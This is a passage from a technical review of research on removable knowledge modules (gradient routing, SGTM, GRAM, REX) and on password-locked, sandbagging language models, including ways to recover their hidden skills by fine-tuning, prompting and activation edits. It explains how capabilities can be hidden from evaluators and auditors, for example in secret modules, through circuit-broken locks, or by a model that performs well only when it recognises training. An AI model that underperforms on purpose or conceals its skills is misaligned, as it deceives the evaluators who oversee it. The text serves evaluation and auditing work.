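where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The mask m(w, x) is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if it may not, so setting every mask to 1 gives ordinary training. The whole network still helps to predict the text, and the mask only controls which weights learn from the errors. After training, the developer deletes the region that learned from the hazardous text.

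The developer must label some of that text, but not all of it. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues tied a single token, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also became associated with that dimension without being labelled, an effect they call *absorption*. Once a region handles a subject, it also helps predict related text, which leaves smaller errors for the rest of the network to learn from. Absorption needs some labelled examples to start, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training would separate a domain this way.

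Cloud and colleagues' largest experiment used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They tied 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised loss by 1.687 on a set of hazardous biology texts published with WMDP and by 1.939 on general web text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, and retrained it on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. Loss ended up 0.182 above its original level on the hazardous set and 0.032 above it on general text, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on hazardous text and 3% less on general text. Leaving the 20 chosen tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

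The effect is selective but modest, and an attack with only two texts is weak. The experiment also had no filtered or unlearned model for comparison. Cloud and colleagues made that comparison in a model with 28 million parameters, using children's stories about trees as the domain to remove. They compared gradient routing with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text. After they corrected for general damage, gradient routing resisted retraining no better than RMU when every tree story was labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the domain than the usual alternative of filtering the labelled stories out of the training data.

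### SGTM and the cost of relearning

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The earlier method still let hazardous text change some weights outside the chosen region. SGTM masks the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer, and treats text differently depending on its label:

| Text | Removable part during prediction | Weights that change |
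|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | On | Removable part only |
| Labelled harmless | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

Switching the removable part off for harmless text trains the rest of the network to work without it, so deleting it later does less damage.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used biology, 3.7% of the text, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. After deleting it, they retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. They did the same with a model treated with the unlearning method RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine,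 chemistry and environmental science.

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The whole corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, and relearning took two thirds as much text, so it was closer to teaching the model biology again than to restoring access to knowledge it still had.

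SGTM also made the model slightly worse at general text, as if it had received 5% less training. A weaker model might relearn anything more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, making all the models equally good at general text at the start. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

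The method also worked when labels were missing. In a bilingual model with 64 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as a model whose training data included only 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

Shilov and colleagues judged these models too small for WMDP scores to be meaningful and measured only loss. A model's poor prediction of encyclopaedia articles is weak evidence about whether it could help with a dangerous experiment.

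Strict separation also weakens the full version, so a developer who wants a strong one must accept a somewhat less thorough removal. Before the deletion, the Wikipedia model only matched an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute at biology. Looser masking raised this compute equivalent to 70%, and the reduced version still fell to 12%, compared with 5% for weak filtering.

### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

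Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several domains at once. Their method, called GRAM, places one small module per domain beside the main MLP in every layer. The output of the combined layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Roland and colleagues trained modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run.

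In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off produced models that performed similarly to those trained on filtered data. Producing five versions by filtering would have taken five times as much training. GRAM did better than filtering when only half of the data had labels. In that case, on the domains it was supposed to lack, the reduced model matched an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched one 85% of the way through.

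Larger models also resisted retraining better, but this trend is hard to interpret. Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens per domain, but the larger models had originally learned from far more data, so the attack became relatively weaker as the models grew. They also measured only loss, and they did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, which nearly every commercial model goes through.

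Restoring a domain in GRAM takes no training. Raising a module's m from 0 to 1 returned performance in its domain to the ordinary level and left general performance unchanged. If the company keeps the modules on its servers, it can turn a version that passed a test into one that would fail it by changing this setting.

Developers could get a similar result with LoRA adapters, a more familiar tool. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the sensitive domains, then taught it each domain through a separate adapter. This worked about as well as GRAM with one adapter attached, but performance dropped when they attached several at once. A company could keep a dangerous skill in a small adapter file that evaluators never see.

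*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model in which each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles has its own set of neurons that can be turned off. Each MLP contains 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and a random-number generator uses an article's title to pick its 100 neurons from the pool. With an article's neurons off, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept facts that other articles also contained. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the removal survived a retraining attack that reversed conventional unlearning in fewer than 10 steps.

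With this design, even an auditor who has the complete file can't find all the model's knowledge unless the right neurons are on. There are far too many possible sets of 100 neurons to try them all. An auditor who knew the scheme could try each title instead, but a developer who wanted to hide something could use a secret string in place of a title.

### Moving knowledge within a finished model

The methods above require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, showed that a developer can also separate hazardous knowledge after training. They worked with three mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, and called their method REX. It has four main steps:

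1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most for hazardous text compared with general text. Add a copy of each, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Let hazardous text change only the copies and general text only the original experts, and train the router to send each kind of text to the right place.
3. Remove the copies, and apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.
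4. Put the copies back to obtain a full version for authorised users.

The table compares the full and reduced versions, which are identical apart from the added experts.

| Model and hazardous domain | WMDP score, full → reduced | MMLU score, full → reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 80.8% → 32.4% | 80.1% → 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 61.9% → 29.6% | 82.4% → 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 71.0% → 33.6% | 72.6% → 68.7% |
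| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 46.5% → 28.2% | 81.4% → 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 52.8% → 26.3% | 84.4% → 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 38.9% → 29.4% | 72.5% → 71.9% |

Removing the experts lowered WMDP scores by 9.5 to 48.4 points. Across 48 comparisons on general benchmarks, some of them made after further fine-tuning, the median change was 0.6 points. The exceptions included the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4, whose score on grade-school mathematics fell by 9.5 points, as much as its WMDP score.

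Unlike in the small Llama models, the low WMDP scores here do not come from a general problem with lettered options, because MMLU scores barely changed. Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts left WMDP scores almost unchanged. These scores do not show how much practical help either version could give.

REX's "relocation" is only partial. Before the RMU step, the models without the added experts still scored 63 to 70% on WMDP biology, so much of the knowledge had stayed where it was. Removing the added experts therefore isn't enough to eliminate the skill, although they are enough to restore it when the rest of the model is present.

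This matters when somebody trains the reduced model further. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. The WMDP biology score of a model treated only with conventional RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. REX's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, but in that experiment Jin and colleagues attached the added experts during the fine-tuning, and these absorbed much of what the model learned about biology. They removed the experts again before the test.

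A member of the public who downloads the reduced model doesn't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced model directly, its score rose to 63.0%. The original model scored 83.2%, so the recovery R is (63.0 − 32.4) / (83.2 − 32.4), or about 0.60. The values for Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 are 0.65 and 0.49. REX therefore protects better than RMU alone, but the score of 42.8% understates how much capability strangers could recover by retraining the model.

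### Which version did the evaluators test?

An evaluator testing the Qwen3.5 model would record 32.4% on WMDP biology with the reduced version and 80.8% with the full version. The added experts, missing from the reduced version, make up about 3% of the experts in each layer of the full one. Both scores are correct, but the lower one can support decisions only about the reduced version.

The reduced file would give an auditor little reason for suspicion. REX adds eight experts per layer and later removes the same eight, so the reduced model has as many experts as the original. The reduced biology version of Intern-S2 did score unevenly, with 68.2% on the MMLU subjects closest to biology and health and 83.2% on the others. But a model that had never seen much biology would probably score similarly, so an auditor could not tell from these scores whether the missing knowledge had never existed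 or was stored in another file.

Even with the full file, an auditor may struggle to find the removable part. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. A classifier identified these locations from the finished weights barely better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.485 compared with 0.438 for guessing. Unlearning methods, which had examples of the details, also targeted the wrong weights, even when they appeared successful from the model's answers. With the true locations, a simple method erased the details well. A developer who keeps a record of the locations therefore has a large advantage over an auditor who must search for them.

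The same question applies to tests of behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated cheating in a removable part of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model cheated on up to 38% of attempts with the part attached and almost never without it.

If anyone can download a model's weights, deleting the hazardous part before release is still much safer than training the model to refuse, because users can't switch on something they don't have. If the model stays on a company's servers, the protection depends on who can change the settings and whether someone could steal the full model. Employees may also use the full version long before outsiders see the reduced one.

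Evaluators can reduce the risk of testing the wrong version by asking for every version the developer plans to use, including internal ones, and recording which weights and settings they tested. They should also fine-tune the reduced version if outsiders will be able to. These precautions work only if the developer discloses that a full version exists. Testing the full version is then the most direct way to learn what the removable part contributes, and the reduced version's score mainly measures how well the removal worked.

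## Password-locked models and recovery by fine-tuning

A model can fail a test of a skill it has, even when evaluators test the right version with every component active. A password-locked model keeps the skill in its weights but is trained not to show it unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models to see whether evaluators without the password could recover the skill by fine-tuning. One good example was often enough. Fine-tuning worked less well when only poor examples were available, and later researchers have built locks that it only partly removes.

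### How to build a lock

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate one set of answers. To install a lock, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to imitate two. With the password in the prompt, it learned to give strong answers, and without the password it learned to answer like a much weaker model. The training set is

D = {(x, y_weak)} ∪ {(p + x + p, y_strong)}

where x is a problem, y_weak and y_strong are the weak and strong answers to it, and p is the password, which appears both before and after the problem. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

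For programming, the strong answers came from the open model Deepseek-7B-Coder, after further training on solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4. The weak answers came from Pythia-1B, an older model. Such a small model often doesn't seriously attempt a programming problem, so the researchers first trained it to imitate the strong answers as well as it could. Without the password, the locked model therefore makes the ordinary mistakes of a weak programmer, so its failures look like a lack of skill.

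The researchers used separate problems to install the lock, unlock it and measure the result, so an improvement on the final set could not come from memorised answers.

### What a few examples restore

To unlock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on good solutions to problems that did not contain the password. They tried this on four realistic tasks:

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Problems | Examples needed to recover most of the skill |
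|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | Often one |
| Mathematics with written reasoning | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | Few, but recovery stayed incomplete |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | A few hundred |

The number of examples needed to recover a capability depends largely on the length of the answers. A program contains many tokens, and each one trains the model towards competent work. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which carries at most two bits. The model can easily memorise it without learning to answer other questions correctly.

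One program is also far too little to teach a model to write code, so when accuracy jumps after a single example, the training must mostly have released a skill the model already had. This argument is weaker for MMLU, because a few hundred examples could teach a model something new.

Explaining errors in code was the exception among the long-form tasks, because accuracy improved after a few examples but never reached the level the model achieved with the password. The strong answers for this task came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote better explanations than a model trained to imitate the reference explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own explanations as examples, the locked model recovered almost completely. Real testers would not have these examples, because they come from the strong model whose behavior the lock hides.

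The results did not depend much on which weak model was used or on the password being a fixed string. In one variation, the model learned to solve math problems well when they were in English and badly when they were in Spanish with a plain-text notation for formulas. A few correct solutions in Spanish were enough to unlock it, even though the training that installed the lock had included none.

Larger models gave similar results. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. Fine-tuning closed 90 to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the locked model with its password.

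### Unlocking spreads to other subjects

An evaluator may have good examples for only some of the capabilities a model might be hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 examples from a single domain and measured accuracy on the others. In mathematics, training on one category of problem or one level of difficulty unlocked the rest completely. When a model was locked on both mathematics and programming, training on one also restored performance on the other. On MMLU, the effect was usually strong but varied with the subject of the examples.

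Unlocking spread even between domains with different passwords, about as strongly as when a single password covered everything. However, these locks were less effective than single-password locks because the models scored higher without the password and lower with it, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty. A less effective lock may be easier to remove, so this is weaker evidence than the single-password result.

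Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correct answers in general are more salient to a model than correct answers in a single subject such as biology. If they are right, the lock acts on something that many subjects share, even when each subject had its own password in training. Evaluators could then unlock hazardous biology capabilities by fine-tuning on harmless examples from history or law.

But it matters whether the model is locked on the subject the fine-tuning examples come from. Greenblatt and colleagues left one domain out of the data used to install a lock, then fine-tuned the model on examples from that domain to see whether this would make the lock easier to remove. Because the lock had spread to that domain too, the model still needed about as many examples as usual. They describe this approach as not very effective, but their results show only that it had no advantage over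 ordinary fine-tuning. In a later experiment with a narrower lock, fine-tuning left the suppressed skill untouched.

### Poor examples

Examples from a mediocre model recovered only part of the hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which is often wrong but better than the weak models that the locked models imitate without the password. The locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B but remained less accurate, often much less, than they were with the password. Adding more examples did not close the gap.

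A locked model could plausibly improve somewhat beyond its teacher, Llama-7B, because reproducing all of the teacher's errors may be harder than answering correctly. With enough training, though, the locked model learns to make many of the same mistakes. Fine-tuning on poor examples weakens the lock but also trains the model to imitate poor work.

This limitation affects real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for skills related to weapons and cyberattacks after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had hidden skills well beyond those of its predecessor, this fine-tuning might have recovered only some of them. Fine-tuning on human-written examples would have the same problem once models become more capable than the people writing them.

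As a check, the researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers. This should not have helped, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training of any kind may therefore weaken the lock, which could account for some of the recovery in the main experiments. The effect was small compared with that of good examples, and it was strongest after four times as many passes over the data, so it explains little of the main result.

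### Reinforcement learning and the first correct answer

When testers have no good examples but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning instead. The model generates its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Programming suits this method because testers can run each solution automatically to check whether it works.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions, including a simple one called *expert iteration*. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random.

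The model's starting accuracy matters so much because it determines how many of the training examples are correct. A model that is right 10% of the time produces about 64 correct answers in a round, so nearly all its training examples are correct. At 1%, it produces about six, or about 10% of the examples, which the next round can build on. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts produces no correct answer in about 94% of rounds, and in those rounds it trains on 64 randomly chosen mistakes.

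Expert iteration and a method based on comparing pairs of answers recovered most of the skill at writing code and explaining errors when the weak policy the locked model imitated was good enough. They did worse in mathematics, where Pythia-1B is so poor that a model imitating it rarely finds a correct solution. Reinforcement learning could not unlock a model that produced random tokens when the password was missing.

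These locks may also have been unusually easy to undo with reinforcement learning. The weak answers came from a model trained to imitate the strong answers, so they included some reasonable attempts that training could reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model hiding a skill for other reasons might never make such an attempt. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning can fail to elicit a capability when the model does not explore.

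### Weak supervision

Training on poor examples and reinforcement learning have different weaknesses, so a tester can benefit from combining them. Imitating poor examples leaves the model short of its full ability, but may make some of its attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning can then reward those attempts and train the model to perform better than the examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned a locked model on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is somewhat better than Pythia-1B, and then applied reinforcement learning. This often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. Continuing the fine-tuning until accuracy stopped rising made the reinforcement learning less effective, possibly because the model had learned to imitate Pythia-7B's mistakes and produced less varied attempts.

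Ryd and colleagues (2026) made this combination their main method in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. Tan and colleagues summarise the method as fine-tuning on weak demonstrations, then reinforcement learning. It suits evaluations in which testers are less skilled than the model, the case that most worries Greenblatt and colleagues.

It still needs a grader that can tell good work from bad. Programming exercises are easy to grade, but the reliable test of a plan to modify a virus is a laboratory experiment that nobody should perform. A grader that rewards plausible but wrong answers would train the model to produce them, and the evaluation could again understate the model's ability.

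### Circuit-broken locks

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* and introduced the *circuit-broken* lock, which is harder to break. It starts as a password lock. A second stage of training then changes the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, when the password is absent. The model still performs well with the password.

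According to Le and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al.) found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Its attempts to edit activations failed, though later work has partly overturned that finding for ordinary password locks. The paper recommended fine-tuning as the most dependable method.

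But fine-tuning does not always open a circuit-broken lock. When Le and colleagues built one themselves in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the skill, because its accuracy with the password stayed within 4 percentage points of the original model's. Detaching the adapter that contained the second stage of training also turned it back into an ordinary password-locked model. A tester who didn't have the password or know about the adapter could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

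Results for the models from *The Elicitation Game* are more mixed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports accuracy for two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions, after elicitation with at most a few correct examples. In "prefilling", the tester writes the first words of the model's reply, here a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer.

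| Elicitation method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

On the ordinary password locks, both prompting methods beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that removing multiple-choice locks takes hundreds of examples. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. The password-locked base model's accuracy after training all its weights had a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs, so a single run could have been very misleading.

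The circuit-broken lock was sometimes easier to open than the ordinary one. On the base model, fine-tuning all the weights reached about twice the accuracy with the circuit-broken lock as with the ordinary one, and LoRA reached about 1.4 times as much. No method did well on the circuit-broken model trained to follow instructions. Evaluators therefore can't rely on one method. Prefilling takes almost no effort and would have revealed a good deal about three of these four models.

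### An audit with unknown models

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew that each model had a lock. A real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is locked or simply weak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic to study this situation.

One team prepared five models, of which two had password locks and three were benign, though some of the benign ones had odd habits that could look suspicious. Both locked models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden string by hacking a computer system. A second team had to identify the locked models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had made them.

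In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rightly suspected Oak, but they also suspected all three benign models and wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They put the probability that one benign model was underperforming at 95%, although it was essentially a copy of the model they were using as a trusted reference.

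In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. They now classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. They caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but changed their minds about Oak and wrongly cleared it.

In the second phase, the testers learned the most from training on a single example. They took one transcript of a Claude model solving a task and trained the suspected model on it for many passes. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been underperforming and always ended above the level it reached with its password, which convinced the testers that it was password-locked.

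They ran out of time to train one of the benign models or to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. After the game, the researchers found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on these exercises by 35 points. Oak's password raised it by only 13, so the recovery R would be 35/13, or about 2.7. An R this far above 1 shows that training on an example removed the lock and also improved performance that the lock had never suppressed.

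The method was better at eliciting skills than at detecting locks, because a single example could also raise the scores of benign models. One benign model gained 10 points on the GPQA science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles. Several benign models improved dramatically at tic-tac-toe, most of them to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example.

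*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers train models on examples of the evaluation tasks, whether or not they suspect underperformance. For a decision about safeguards, it often doesn't matter whether a low score came from a lock or from weak elicitation, as long as the evaluator corrects it. The cause matters more for determining whether the developer cheated, but this audit provides little evidence about that.

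### When training on other tasks fails

The audit also tested how far unlocking spreads to other tasks. Training Cedar on one science question raised its scores by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Similarly, in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, examples from one domain unlocked capabilities in others.

In Oak, by contrast, one example from the reasoning puzzles raised the puzzle score by 7 points but did not improve hacking. This is probably because Oak had no lock on the puzzles, so it could learn from the example without changing whatever suppressed its hacking skills, whereas Cedar could imitate a good answer only by overcoming its lock.

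For dangerous capabilities, a narrow lock, which hides only the hazardous skill, is more worrying than a broad one. A developer who wants to pass an evaluation has no reason to make a model bad at everything, and would lose customers by doing so. With a narrow lock, fine-tuning on harmless examples may not recover the skill, and the evaluator needs at least one good example of the hazardous task.

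The testers also tried training the models to comply with harmful requests, in case the underperformance was a kind of refusal. The models soon stopped refusing, but neither locked model's scores improved, and most scores fell. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had succeeded with this method, often using training material much closer to the evaluation.

### Are trained locks too easy to open?

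The main objection to all these experiments is that a researcher's lock may be much shallower than whatever hides a capability in a real model. Greenblatt and colleagues installed their locks with a short round of fine-tuning, and earlier research suggests that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that more fine-tuning can undo. The locks also use a very simple condition, since the model only has to check for a string. If the locks are shallow, the success of a single example may be due more to the weakness of the lock than to the strength of the method.

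Other researchers' experience supports this. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post, reports that it was difficult to train sandbagging models that withstand even weak retraining. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that success on models this easy to elicit provides little evidence about more capable ones.

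To answer the objection, Greenblatt and colleagues locked small models from the start of training. The models had 18 million parameters and learned to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers, writing down the result after each function. Without the password, the models had to skip 16 of the 32 functions, passing the numbers on unchanged. For comparison, the researchers trained other models to do the whole task correctly, then added the lock by fine-tuning.

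The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as many examples to reach the same accuracy, but fine-tuning still unlocked all of them with a small number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that their main results do not depend on adding the lock at the end.

That conclusion about the timing of the lock is fair, but the experiment doesn't answer most of the objection. The models were about 400 times smaller than those in the main experiments and performed a toy task. Their lock still depended on a single token, and their training included correct answers throughout, so the full skill stayed readily available. The experiment also gives the critics some support, because locking from scratch made recovery harder and, among the locks installed by fine-tuning, those trained on more data were harder to remove. Nobody knows how far this trend would continue in a large model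 that learned to suppress a skill over a long period of training.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge several of these differences. A real model might hide a skill under conditions much more complicated than a missing password. The skill might also be less *salient*, so that the model is less likely to use it even after some attempt to elicit it. A locked model was recently trained to give excellent answers to the kind of problem in the test, which may be why one example is enough to recover them. A model that has never used its knowledge in that way could need many more examples.

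The results are most relevant to a developer who installs a simple lock on purpose, because the experiments roughly reproduce what that developer would do. They are less informative about skills that a model fails to show by accident, and they do not show what would happen if a model itself decided to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that such a model might adapt to attempts to elicit its skills, for instance by performing well whenever it recognises that it is in training and underperforming elsewhere. But it might also be easier to catch than Cedar, because it may have to reason in writing about when and how to fail, while Cedar follows a habit it learned in training.

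The circuit-broken locks are probably the best evidence that the objection matters in practice. In Le and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning almost fully opened ordinary locks, but the same kind of fine-tuning closed less than a fifth of the gap when the lock reached deeper into the network. An evaluator who trains a suspicious model on one example and sees no improvement has ruled out very little. Training on several hundred good examples of the task itself, combined with prefilling and other simple prompting methods, is a much more demanding test.

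## Locating the lock and undoing it with small interventions

Fine-tuning can open a lock without revealing where it is. If the lock depends on a small part of the network, a tester could instead find that part and change it while the model runs, without retraining. Such edits restored nearly all of a hidden skill when the signal to underperform ran along one direction of the residual stream, but almost none when the lock acted across many layers.

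### One direction that carries the signal

Tan and colleagues put four kinds of lock on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B:

- an instruction in the prompt to answer wrongly
- a password lock, which they installed by fine-tuning
- an evaluation lock, from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers when the prompt announced an evaluation and correct answers otherwise
- a circuit-broken lock

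They trained every lock except the instruction five times per model, which gave 48 locked models in total. The test used multiple-choice science questions.

To find the signal, they ran each model on 40 questions under two conditions, one in which it answered honestly and one in which the lock was active. After every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The direction at a given layer is

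v = (h̄_honest − h̄_locked) / ‖h̄_honest − h̄_locked‖

where h̄_honest and h̄_locked are the average states under the two conditions. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The position of any state h along this direction is then a single number, h·v. The edit replaces that number with its average honest value, t, and leaves the rest of the state alone:

h → h + (t − h·v)v, where t = h̄_honest·v

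For Llama-3-8B, the edit consists of 4,097 numbers, and anyone running the model on their own computer could apply it. The value of t is the same for every question, so the edit contains no information about which option is correct, and any knowledge that reappears must already have been in the model.

Tan and colleagues explain the effect in two steps. Early layers detect that the password is missing or that the prompt indicates an evaluation, and they add a signal along v. A later layer combines this signal with information about the question to determine the answer. An edit therefore works only after the last layer that adds the signal and before the layer that uses it. If the edit comes earlier, the following layers add the signal again, and by the time the signal has been used, the answer is stored in other parts of the stream.

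The table shows the median recovery R from an edit at one layer. The last column counts the runs in which R was at least 0.7.

| Lock | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Password | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 12 of 15 |
| Evaluation | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 13 of 15 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 of 15 |

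Without circuit breaking, the edit worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median R of 0.96, compared with about 0.02 for circuit-broken locks. When Tan and colleagues reused the directions and layers on a second set of science questions, the edit worked in 25 of the 33 runs and the median fell to 0.82.

Guessing cannot explain these recoveries, because it would give the password-locked models an R of only about 0.25. But the evaluation locks were rather crude. In 10 of the 15 runs, the locked model gave the same letter for every question, which any evaluator would notice.

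### How well the two-step explanation holds up

The explanation predicts fairly well where to edit. The layer that added most to the signal was usually close to the layer where the edit worked best, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 33 runs.

It is much worse at predicting which runs will fail. Tan and colleagues estimated when each model settled on its answer by finding the layer at which states that led to the same letter suddenly became more similar. If the largest addition to the signal comes after that layer, no single edit should fully work. They estimated that the largest addition came after that layer in five runs, but a single edit worked in all five, with R between 0.85 and 1.00. In the five runs where a single edit failed, at least one layer should have been suitable, according to the estimates.

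Tan and colleagues attribute one of the failures to layers that kept adding to the signal after the peak. In another, they think many layers each added some signal and settled part of the answer. Both explanations are reasonable, but an auditor relying only on the estimates would have expected the opposite result in all ten of these runs. The weak point is probably the estimate of when the model settles on an answer.

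An auditor would have to try both a single edit and edits to many layers, because editing more layers does not reliably work. Editing every layer in the upper two thirds of the network opened two of the five models that had resisted a single edit. But it recovered less than the single edit in 11 of the 33 runs, and in two Qwen runs R fell from about 1.0 to 0.44 and 0.57.

### Why the size of the edit matters

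Le and colleagues call the same edit *reference-grafting*, because it copies a value from an honest reference run. They applied it at up to five layers in the eleven password-locked models that fine-tuning had unlocked. It recovered 94 to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing any weights. Two to five pairs of honest and locked runs were enough to find the direction.

A more common edit removes a direction by setting the model's position along it to zero. On the same eleven models, this recovered from 6 to 101% of the gap. The results appear to vary this much because the lock works like a switch with a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked position was about −28 and the unlocked position about +68. When Le and colleagues moved the model gradually from one to the other, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance and then rose steeply, with the midpoint of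 the rise 61% of the way along, at about +31. Zero is only 29% of the way along, so setting the position to zero left this lock mostly closed.

The threshold may also explain why *The Elicitation Game* could not recover hidden skills by editing activations. Its method added a fixed amount along a direction, which can easily fall short of the threshold. Le and colleagues tested reference-grafting on that study's password-locked models and recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral, but only 44% on a Gemma model.

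The edit also worked for writing code, but less consistently. It recovered 92 to 105% of the gap in three models specialised in programming. In Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, it recovered 39% and lowered accuracy with the password by 22 points.

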